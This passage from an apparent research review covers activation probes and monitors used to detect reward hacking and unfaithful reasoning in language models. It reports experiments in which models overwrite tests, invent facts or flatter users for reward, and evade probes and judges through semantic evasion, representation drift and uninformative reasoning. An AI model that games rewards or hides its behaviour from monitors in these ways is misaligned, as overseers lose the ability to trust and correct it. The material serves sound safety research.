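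On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the text reader's accuracy rose than the other two methods' accuracy. A difference near zero means that they rose at about the same rate.

| | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | GPT-OSS, MMLU | GPT-OSS, GPQA |
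|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in slope, probe and text reader | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| Gap in slope, forced answer and text reader | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.334 | 0.185 |
| Tokens saved by stopping early | 67.7% | 33.4% | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy kept after stopping early | 96.7% | 100.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% |

The last two rows come from stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 95% confidence. Much of the later reasoning on MMLU-Redux was evidently not needed to get the answer right.

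In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Reconsideration, sudden realization or backtracking appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. These behaviors therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, at least on average, but their timing had no consistent relation to sudden shifts in the probe's prediction.

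An answer that a probe can read from activations may still change. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that was correct in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Forced answering supports the claim that the model already had an answer in many cases, but it can't show that the remaining reasoning could not have changed that answer. Part of the gap between the probe and the text reader comes from the instruction that let the text reader withhold an answer.

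### Harder tasks and simple word counts

A probe can score well by picking up a feature that happens to accompany the property it is meant to detect in its training data. Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks to make this shortcut harder, with labels mostly from resampling or forced answers. They tested each method on data like its training data and on data from a different source.

One baseline was TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that appear in few responses. A simple classifier then makes predictions from the weighted counts. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that activations provide information beyond the text's vocabulary.

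For seven of the tasks, the main score was recall multiplied by the share of negatives correctly identified. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. On average across these tasks, TF-IDF and attention probes were clearly above chance on unfamiliar data, and all the trained classifiers beat GPT-5.2 reading the text. No method was best everywhere:

- Probes did best at predicting whether the model would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. All of them had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 expected the reasoning to end in at least 93% of cases, when the true share was half.
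- In detecting whether a hint from a "Stanford professor" had influenced the answer, the attention probe scored 0.60 on familiar data and 0.67 on unfamiliar data. TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40, and GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46.
- In detecting whether the model had agreed with a user just to please them, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but fell to about chance on judgments of sarcasm. TF-IDF lost the least.
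- Nothing worked well for recognizing an answer that the model rarely gives. TF-IDF kept 98% of its score on unfamiliar data, but that score was only 0.25.

These comparisons are rough. The test for the end of reasoning had only 58 examples, and each task used a single model. The trained classifiers also had far more examples than GPT-5.2, so we can't conclude that probes are generally better than language models. The results still show that a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a word-count baseline and a test on data from another source.

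### Predicting the effect of an edit

If activations reveal why a model did something, they should help predict what it would do under different conditions. In August, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested this with behaviors that arose without a planted hint.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that called a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. The names had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when an automated investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

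The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no predictions. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that an edit would matter. It saw the original conversation, either alone or with one of three tools for reading the target model's activations:

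- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a small number of active features from a large dictionary, each with a short description.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro gave the same result, as did many changes to the prompts and settings.

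The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but they misled the predictor about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but didn't connect the two. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to have a hidden quirk, where a concept that appeared in the activations but not in the prompt was often enough to reveal the quirk. For natural behavior, the cause was usually in the prompt, which the predictor could already read.

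This result doesn't apply directly to probes trained for one purpose, because all three tools are general-purpose. The target models also mostly answered without a chain of thought, though a test on a reasoning model gave no improvement either. Some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

Training on the experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior, and on new cases both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. When the researchers trained two small models on data about each other, each did as well as the model that the data described, so a model's special access to its own activations had little to do with the result. Causal labels can produce a useful predictor that reads only text.

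### Decodable information and used information

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that networks can encode properties their task doesn't require, even random noise. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one.

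A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed objects, but swapping those activations had no effect.

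To test whether a model uses what a linear probe reads, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the model continue:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] × w

The probe's weighted sum is now zero, so a change in the output is evidence that the model used something along that direction. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the information, because the same information may also exist in other directions. The edit can also damage unrelated information, so the test needs a control. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds the direction of an answer probe to the activations instead of removing it, and compares the effect with that of adding a random direction at right angles to the probe's. If any large change to the activations could flip the answer, both directions would flip it about equally often.

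*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe whose direction was already known to affect the model's behavior. Gemma-2-9B judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", as estimated from gradients. Only 11–14% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

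They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements they had not used to rank the features, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

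Part of the explanation is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned features.

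Even the effective features did not simply turn honesty on or off. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate. An intervention can therefore confirm that a signal affects the output without confirming that researchers have labeled the signal correctly.

A probe that only raises alarms can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Using such a probe is riskier if its score enters the reward, because training could then change the signal without changing the behavior.

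### Blind spots before any optimization

Probes can fail when the data changes, even if nothing is training the model to evade them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. A probe's threshold may also stop working while the probe still ranks cases fairly well. When Ivanova and colleagues moved from moral dilemmas to sarcasm, AUROC held up much better than the scores that depended on a threshold.

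Other failures arise when the property is correlated with something easier to detect. In the same task, responses that gave in to the user also tended to be more uncertain throughout, and a baseline that measured only this uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data. A probe could do equally well there without detecting whether the model was trying to please the user, and would then miss a model that gives in confidently. Length can have a similar effect, since a long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end, so Ivanova and colleagues matched their test examples by length.

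The hardest gaps to notice are cases that never received a label. The step-importance probes learned only from mathematics problems that the model solved and needed its reasoning to solve, so their training data included no responses that reached a wrong answer. The filters left 15% to 47% of the problems, depending on the model and problem set. Ivanova and colleagues likewise dropped cases where the 50 continuations disagreed too much, so their scores for predicting the end of reasoning apply only to clear cases.

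A probe trained on one kind of reward hack may miss another. For example, if it is trained only on answers copied from a problem's label, it may not detect a model that does the arithmetic correctly and then adds a minus sign to fool the checker. Test accuracy can't reveal this gap if the test set also contains only copied answers.

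## When does training exploit a monitor's blind spots?

A monitor that lowers the reward of flagged rollouts deters reward hacking only if hacking then earns less reward than honest work. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and 3.0 more if it passed the tests. The model could overwrite those tests, so a successful hack earned 3.5. A response flagged by the monitor lost 3.0.

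Consider a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. At the point where hacking usually broke out, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. The expected rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work gets a higher reward here. With the same false-positive rate, the break-even recall is 75%, where a hack would also get 1.25 (3.5 − 3.0 × 0.75).

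More generally, if the model solves a share s of the problems and the penalty is P, honest work pays better when

P × (recall − false-positive rate) > 3.0 × (1 − s)

At a penalty of 3.0, the monitor deters hacking only if its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by more than 0.65, the share of problems the model fails. Doubling the penalty halves the required gap. At a penalty of 1.5, no monitor could deter hacking, because even under a perfect monitor a hack would be worth 2.0 and an honest attempt only 1.55.

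These averages don't reflect the hardest problems. On a question the model never solves, an honest attempt is worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A hack is still worth 0.8, so within that question's group the hack is worth more even under the 90% monitor.

### One weak spot in an accurate monitor

A high average recall can also hide a kind of hack that the monitor usually misses. For example, the model might start with two kinds:

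| Kind of hack | Share of early hacks | Recall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 96% | 0.62 |
| Rare | 10% | 20% | 2.90 |

Overall recall is 88%, well above the break-even point. But the rare kind of hack gets more than twice the reward of honest work, so each update makes it more common. Once it makes up 90% of hacks, overall recall falls to 28%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

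If the monitor instead missed 12% of all hacks at random, no kind of hack would earn more reward than another, and the model would have no pattern to learn.

### Real and simulated monitors

Wong and colleagues tested this difference with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three environments:

| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | The model can overwrite the tests |
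| Medical chat | Give the same advice as a physician | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

They didn't prompt or fine-tune the model to hack. They ran each setting with ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. Each update used 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, and training lasted 400 updates, or 200 for biographies. They counted a coding run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if accuracy fell below half its starting level. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in hacking.

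The researchers used two real monitors. One was a probe they had trained to detect deception in unrelated datasets. The other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model that read each response and scored it for reward hacking. They also simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping the true labels at random.

The model still hacked in most coding runs when either real monitor was used as a penalty. The break-even formula suggests one reason. On test responses that included hacks from unmonitored runs, the probe had a recall of 51% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, a gap of 0.41. The judge had a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, a gap of 0.64. Hacking therefore earned more reward than honest work under the probe and about the same under the judge, even before the model had adapted to either.

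The number of errors a monitor makes before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. The simulated 70% monitor had a gap of only 0.40, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors. Its errors followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to produce the hacks the monitor missed.

### Semantic evasion and representation drift

A model can escape a probe in two ways. Semantic evasion is a shift toward outputs that the probe already misjudged before training. Representation drift is a change in the probe's score for the same text when the activations come from the trained model instead of the original one:

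drift = score on the trained model's activations − score on the original model's activations

The coding probe flagged responses that scored above 0.48. Two hacks could both end up below that threshold for different reasons:

| | Score with original model | Score with trained model | Drift | Why the probe misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hack | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | It would have missed this text before training |
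| Second hack | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | The activations have changed |

Wong and colleagues found that semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty. Drift followed only after hacking had become common. An overseer who examined only the final model would see both evasion and drift, and could wrongly conclude that drift had allowed the hacking to start.

Drift was also mostly confined to the layer the probe read. With a probe on layer 22 of 36, scores fell in that layer and somewhat in layer 18, but not in layer 9. They rose slightly in layers 27 and 35. Probes on other layers might therefore reveal a problem that the main probe misses.

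The researchers then trained a probe on actual hacks from three unmonitored runs, which raised recall to 92% on test responses. They used this probe as a penalty in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds. It suppressed hacking in both groups. There was no drift on the repeated seeds, but drift averaged −0.32 on the new seeds, at least as much as with the original probe (−0.24). A probe may have to match a run very closely to avoid drift, and few developers could afford to do a whole run twice. The result may also overstate how well the probe works, because the problems it was trained on overlapped with those in these runs.

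Drift can occur even when the model never hacks. In one run without hacking, a probe with a very low threshold initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false positives, but by the end it flagged almost none. When the researchers then tested the probe on hacks from earlier runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, although nothing in the model's outputs had indicated a problem.

### How a judge loses accuracy

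The judge read only text, so changes in the model's activations could not affect it directly. Its accuracy still fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it as a penalty. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same responses. A second judge is therefore not an independent check if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might not have had the same weaknesses.

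An automated analysis found features of the responses that correlated with the judge's mistakes. Among reward hacks, two such features became more common under monitoring, rising from about 5% to 29% and from about 5% to 21%. The feature most strongly correlated with correct detection fell from 42% to 6%. All the correlations were weak (at most 0.17), so no single feature explains the loss of accuracy.

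A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both caught 67% of hacks in the initial test, with similar false-positive rates. But the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

### Penalty size, screening and easier problems

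A larger penalty discourages hacking but also increases the reward for escaping the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Runs with a higher ratio hacked less often (r = −0.65) and had slightly more drift (r = −0.24). Penalties equal to half the correctness reward did not prevent hacking, as the break-even formula predicts.

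The largest penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the correctness reward, the model stopped trying to solve the problems in 40% of runs and produced useless responses that the probe did not flag. Drift was much larger in these runs, averaging −0.62.

The difference between a penalty and screening is easiest to see in a group of four rollouts:

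| Rollout | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Hack, flagged | 0.5 | −1 | Dropped |
| Hack, missed | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |

Screening and penalties both reinforce a hack the monitor misses. But only a penalty pushes the model away from the flagged hack, so it gives the monitor's score more influence on the update. In the experiments, screening with a probe prevented drift completely but didn't stop semantic evasion. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

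Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. A response counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong, so the screen kept responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. The model learned to overwrite tests from these responses.

Easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. The untrained model scored 49% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set hacked, compared with all runs on the harder set. Hacking also started about 70 updates later on average on the easier set. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 updates made little difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking.

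The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain part of this. If one response in a group of 16 hacks successfully and the others all fail, its advantage is +3.87. If seven of the others solve the problem honestly, each of the eight successes gets an advantage of +1. The first few hacks therefore have much less influence on a model that often succeeds without them.

In the other two environments, the researchers combined several of these changes. They lowered the monitor's threshold, used easier problems, and either screened with a probe or penalized with a stronger judge. In medical chat, this cut hacking by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. The improved probe also flagged 48% of clean responses in a separate test. For biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe by only 9.

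### Does an ordinary penalty cause drift?

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied a similar coding environment and came to a different conclusion about drift. Their model could earn reward by hardcoding the expected test results, and training penalized outputs that a deception probe flagged. They found that the model could stay honest or develop one of two kinds of obfuscation. A model with an obfuscated policy writes deceptive text that the probe doesn't flag, which resembles semantic evasion. A model with obfuscated activations writes deceptive text that the probe would once have flagged but now misses because the model's internal representations have changed. The model can also keep hacking openly if the penalty is too small, as in the low-penalty runs by Wong and colleagues.

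Training produced honest models when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty (GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy) were high enough. The probe penalty makes hacking less rewarding, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move toward outputs that the probe misses.

The two studies disagree about the cause of drift. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without a probe penalty, and the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Wong and colleagues concluded that an ordinary penalty is enough to teach a model to change its representations.

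There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a penalty causes drift directly. The expected reward is

sum over responses y of p(y) × R(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model writes y and R(y) is its reward. Changing the model's parameters can change p, which determines what the model writes. Because the probe reads activations, it can also change R, the score of the same text. GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number and follows only the change in p. No part of the update aims to lower the probe's score on a given text, so any drift has to be a by-product of changing what the model writes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* likewise argues that its result is what theory predicts for this family of methods.

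The best evidence on the other side is that the drift was concentrated around the monitored layer and disappeared with screening, even in runs where the model still hacked. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a model's internal features changed most in its last layers, with about 28% of the active features replaced by the end of training. That pattern doesn't match drift concentrated around a middle layer, though the two studies measured different things. Wong and colleagues don't give a drift figure for unmonitored runs, which would be the most direct comparison.

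*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides some evidence against their conclusion. It reports training a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compares several ways of using a probe. Including the probe's score in the reward was one of the two methods that kept the model's representations closest to the original model's. The effect of a penalty may therefore depend on the model, the probe and the training settings.

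Drift can stop a probe from working without removing the information it detects from the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful responses during fine-tuning because its scores fell for both harmful and harmless responses. The two groups remained separable, so a newly trained probe could still have distinguished them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training updates. A linear map with an offset, fitted without new labels, restored their accuracy in all nine cases.

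### When reasoning hides a hack without any monitor

Qwen3-4B answered without a chain of thought in all these experiments, so applying the results to monitors that read reasoning is an inference. Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied reasoning directly in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and found that a model's reasoning can fail to reveal a hack even when no monitor has influenced training.

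They trained each of three models twice on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward that contradicted them. No reward depended on the reasoning. A separate language model then read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

| Task | What the wrong reward favored | Hack rate | Monitoring score |
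|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Exceeding the stated word limit | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Judging | Preferring one company's model when people rated both responses equally | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

The monitoring score is the share of rollouts the monitor flags in the wrongly rewarded model multiplied by the share it leaves unflagged in the correctly rewarded one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.25. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the rollouts that contained hacking.

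In the length task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In coding, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a few uninformative words. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained relevant information, such as a draft of the solution, and it barely helped on the judging task.

The goal stayed hidden even when it didn't directly conflict with the instructions. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitoring score for the length task fell from 0.32 to 0.23. But one of the three models became easier to monitor, because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which implied a long response.

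Yan and Hewitt also gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the output. In the length task, 85–93% of these outputs exceeded the limit, which had been set so that only about 10% of the original models' responses would exceed it. The reasoning therefore had a large effect on length, even though the monitor usually found nothing suspicious in it.

The experiment mainly shows that the models' reasoning stayed uninformative as hacking spread, not that it became less informative, as the title suggests. The models hardly hacked before training, so there was no earlier period when their reasoning openly revealed hacking. Two of the three hacks were simple habits that needed little planning, and a monitor that checked the output would have caught them. The findings may not apply to hacks that a model can carry out only by reasoning about them.

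Yan and Hewitt tested one remedy in which another language model compared high-reward and low-reward rollouts to infer what the reward favored. They then repeated the training with this description added to half of the prompts, so that the model learned to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. On the judging task, the monitor also flagged more of the correctly rewarded models, because the inferred description of their reward sounded suspicious too.

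### What exploitation requires

When a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the monitor is part of the grader, and a hack it misses is like a wrong answer marked correct. Research on faulty graders therefore helps explain when training exploits a monitor's blind spots. The first condition is that the error is systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic and planted different errors in the program that checked their answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

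| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did little damage to the training, but a single word could ruin it. A word's effect depended on the behavior that came with it. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained sound arithmetic, but "python" led the model to write code and make up the code's output.

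The second condition is a path the model can reach. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did no harm. Egashira and colleagues also tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they recorded how common it was at first and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

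| Phrase | Share of early responses | Quality of those responses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Below average | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Below average | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Above average | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Above average | 68% |

A common phrase that accompanied poor answers was the most damaging, while a rarer phrase of this kind disappeared during training. The model learned to use a phrase that accompanied good answers, whether or not it was common, and progress stalled because almost every response earned full reward.

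Earlier training can also give a model a way to start hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. A flaw is much less dangerous if a model cannot learn to trigger it. In another study covered by the review, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs, but such programs did not become more common over 800 updates.

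The third condition is that exploiting the flaw earns enough reward. When Egashira and colleagues made hacks using the "python" flaw earn reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it. At 80% of the time, training slowed but didn't collapse completely. A monitor can therefore have a blind spot that never matters, as long as it still catches enough of those hacks to keep their reward too low for models to use them.

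The last condition is that training runs for enough updates. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two. Experiments that stop early could miss biases that models take longer to exploit.

Rare hacks are especially easy to miss. If one rollout in a million contains a particular hack, a run of 400 updates with 256 rollouts each has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's five million rollouts, the same hack would probably appear about five times.

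## Can a cheap score guide training without the model learning to fool it?

Several groups have used scores that take little compute to guide training, and report that the model improved instead of learning to fool the score. How convincing these reports are depends on whether the scoring model stayed frozen, how much reward a good score could earn, and whether the researchers measured success with anything other than the score.

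### Filtering out padded reasoning

Parekh and Goyal wanted models to stop reasoning at the commitment point, where forced answering first gives the correct answer. They call everything after it reasoning theater. Their method, ProFIL, trains a probe once to recognize such steps and then freezes it. During reinforcement learning, the probe estimates how likely each step is to be theater, and the average over a rollout's steps is its score, s. If r is the ordinary reward and τ a threshold, then

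filtered reward = r if s < τ, otherwise 0

advantage = (filtered reward − group mean) / group standard deviation if s < τ, otherwise 0

The threshold was 0.2 for coding and 0.5 for the other tasks. The table shows the effect on a group of four rollouts, two with correct answers, when the probe flags B.

| Rollout | Ordinary GRPO | ProFIL filter | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
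| B, correct but flagged | +1 | 0 | Dropped |
| C and D, wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The filter's effect is between those of a penalty and screening. As in screening, B has no advantage of its own, but it still counts as a zero in the group's mean, which raises A's advantage. A wrong rollout that the probe flags also gets an advantage of zero, so padding can prevent a wrong answer from receiving a negative advantage.

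The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model rather than the model being trained, so the same text always gets the same score. This rules out representation drift but not semantic evasion.

Parekh and Goyal report that theater fell by 11–100% across four tasks, compared with training without the filter. The underlying counts are less impressive for some tasks:

| Task | Flagged without filter | Flagged with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
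|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 35 of 131 | 10 of 131 | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 8 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Tool use | 52.7% of planning blocks | 46.8% of planning blocks | 52.9% | 55.9% |

The 100% reduction is a drop from three responses to none. Only the coding result is clearly larger than chance would explain, and all the counts come from the same probe that was used to guide training.

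The coding accuracies in the table are for the final models, choosing the most probable token at each step. The paper's main table gives the best validation score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. The drop from 21.4% to 18.3% is only four problems and may be chance, but these figures don't support a claim that the filter improved coding. Each condition also had only one training run.

The filter may have a drawback on hard problems, because theater was more common in successful responses. In the coding model trained without the filter, rollouts in the top third for theater solved about 33% of problems, compared with about 9% for those in the bottom third. Removing rollouts with a lot of theater therefore removes many correct solutions from the training signal.

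Parekh and Goyal ran several checks that didn't rely on the probe's scores. In one, GPT-4.1 judged 100 coding responses from each model without seeing any scores. It rated 49% of responses as faithful for the model without the filter and 73% for the model with it. That is a 47% drop in unfaithful responses, smaller than the 72% drop measured by the probe. In a second test, a judge compared pairs of responses and found the unfiltered model's response more padded in 71% of mathematics pairs but only 57% of coding pairs.

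They also used forced answering to give coding rollouts new labels, and the frozen probe still separated the two classes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). This is evidence against semantic evasion, but the perfect score is surprising because the same probe had reached only 0.928 on held-out data before training. The new examples may have been easier. A new probe trained on the updated model's activations gave similar results, with theater falling from 29.0% to 6.9%.

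Shorter responses don't explain the improvement. Training with a length penalty produced the shortest coding responses, but the probe flagged 37% of them, compared with 27% without the penalty. ProFIL mainly stopped the model from restarting a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". These headings appeared in 72% of the unfiltered model's high-theater responses and in none of the filtered model's 131 responses.

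### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

AtManRL rewards reasoning for influencing the answer. Höth and colleagues add a number m to each reasoning token's attention score before the model turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j ∝ exp(score of token j + m of token j)

An m of zero changes nothing, while an m of −2.3 cuts a token's weight relative to the others to a tenth. The values of m make up the mask. If the mask has to restore a token's weight for the model to recover its answer, the answer depends on that token. The saliency reward favors reasoning that the answer depends on. The mask has to be fitted separately to each rollout, so there is no fixed scorer like the one in ProFIL.

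The first version, from April, trained one 3-billion-parameter model, which wrote shorter reasoning with about the same accuracy. That version did not test whether the reasoning had become more faithful.

The revised version of the AtManRL paper adds two tests. One inserts a mistake into the reasoning and counts how often the answer changes. The other adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses the same kinds of tests, and its hint test counts a response as faithful only if it gives the hint as the reason for a changed answer. Its ranking excludes a model trained directly on the hint test, because a test used as a reward is no longer an independent measure. AtManRL's reward comes from attention, so its two tests are at least partly independent of the reward.

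The length of the reasoning affects both tests. One wrong number can derail a three-step solution more easily than a thirty-step one, where the model has more chances to recover. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that a length penalty alone made two models more likely to acknowledge that a hint had determined their answer. Höth and colleagues therefore trained a series of models with different length penalties to show how much of each improvement shorter reasoning could produce without the saliency reward.

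Across three small models and four benchmarks, AtManRL beat this series by 3.9–4.0 percentage points on the mistake test and by 5.7–7.7 points on the hint test. Its accuracy matched that of length-penalty models with responses of similar length. The gains are modest, but the comparison is stronger than the one in the first version.

Using both tests is also better than relying on hints alone. Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2026) argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and recommend adding tests that corrupt the reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, 2026) warn that progress on a single faithfulness measure can mislead, because different measures reflect different behaviors.

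### A probe as the source of reward

ProFIL's probe can only remove reward. A probe whose score is the reward has much more influence. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such a probe to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B. These answers were not chains of thought, but the training problem is the same.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims using web search to provide labels for two probes that find claims and flag the doubtful ones. The model being trained then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction was good. The reward was their score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the response was legible and relevant. These reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, and the training loop used no fact-checker.

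The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This included picking the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction according to the probes. The total has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in ordinary writing.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
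- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

Much of this reduction did not require reinforcement learning. The original model achieved roughly a 31% reduction when given the same monitor and allowed to insert its own corrections. The 10 points from ordinary writing are the clearest evidence that rewarding the probe's score improved the model.

Gemini graded the results with web search, so a response could not succeed just by scoring well on the probes. But Gemini used the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand.

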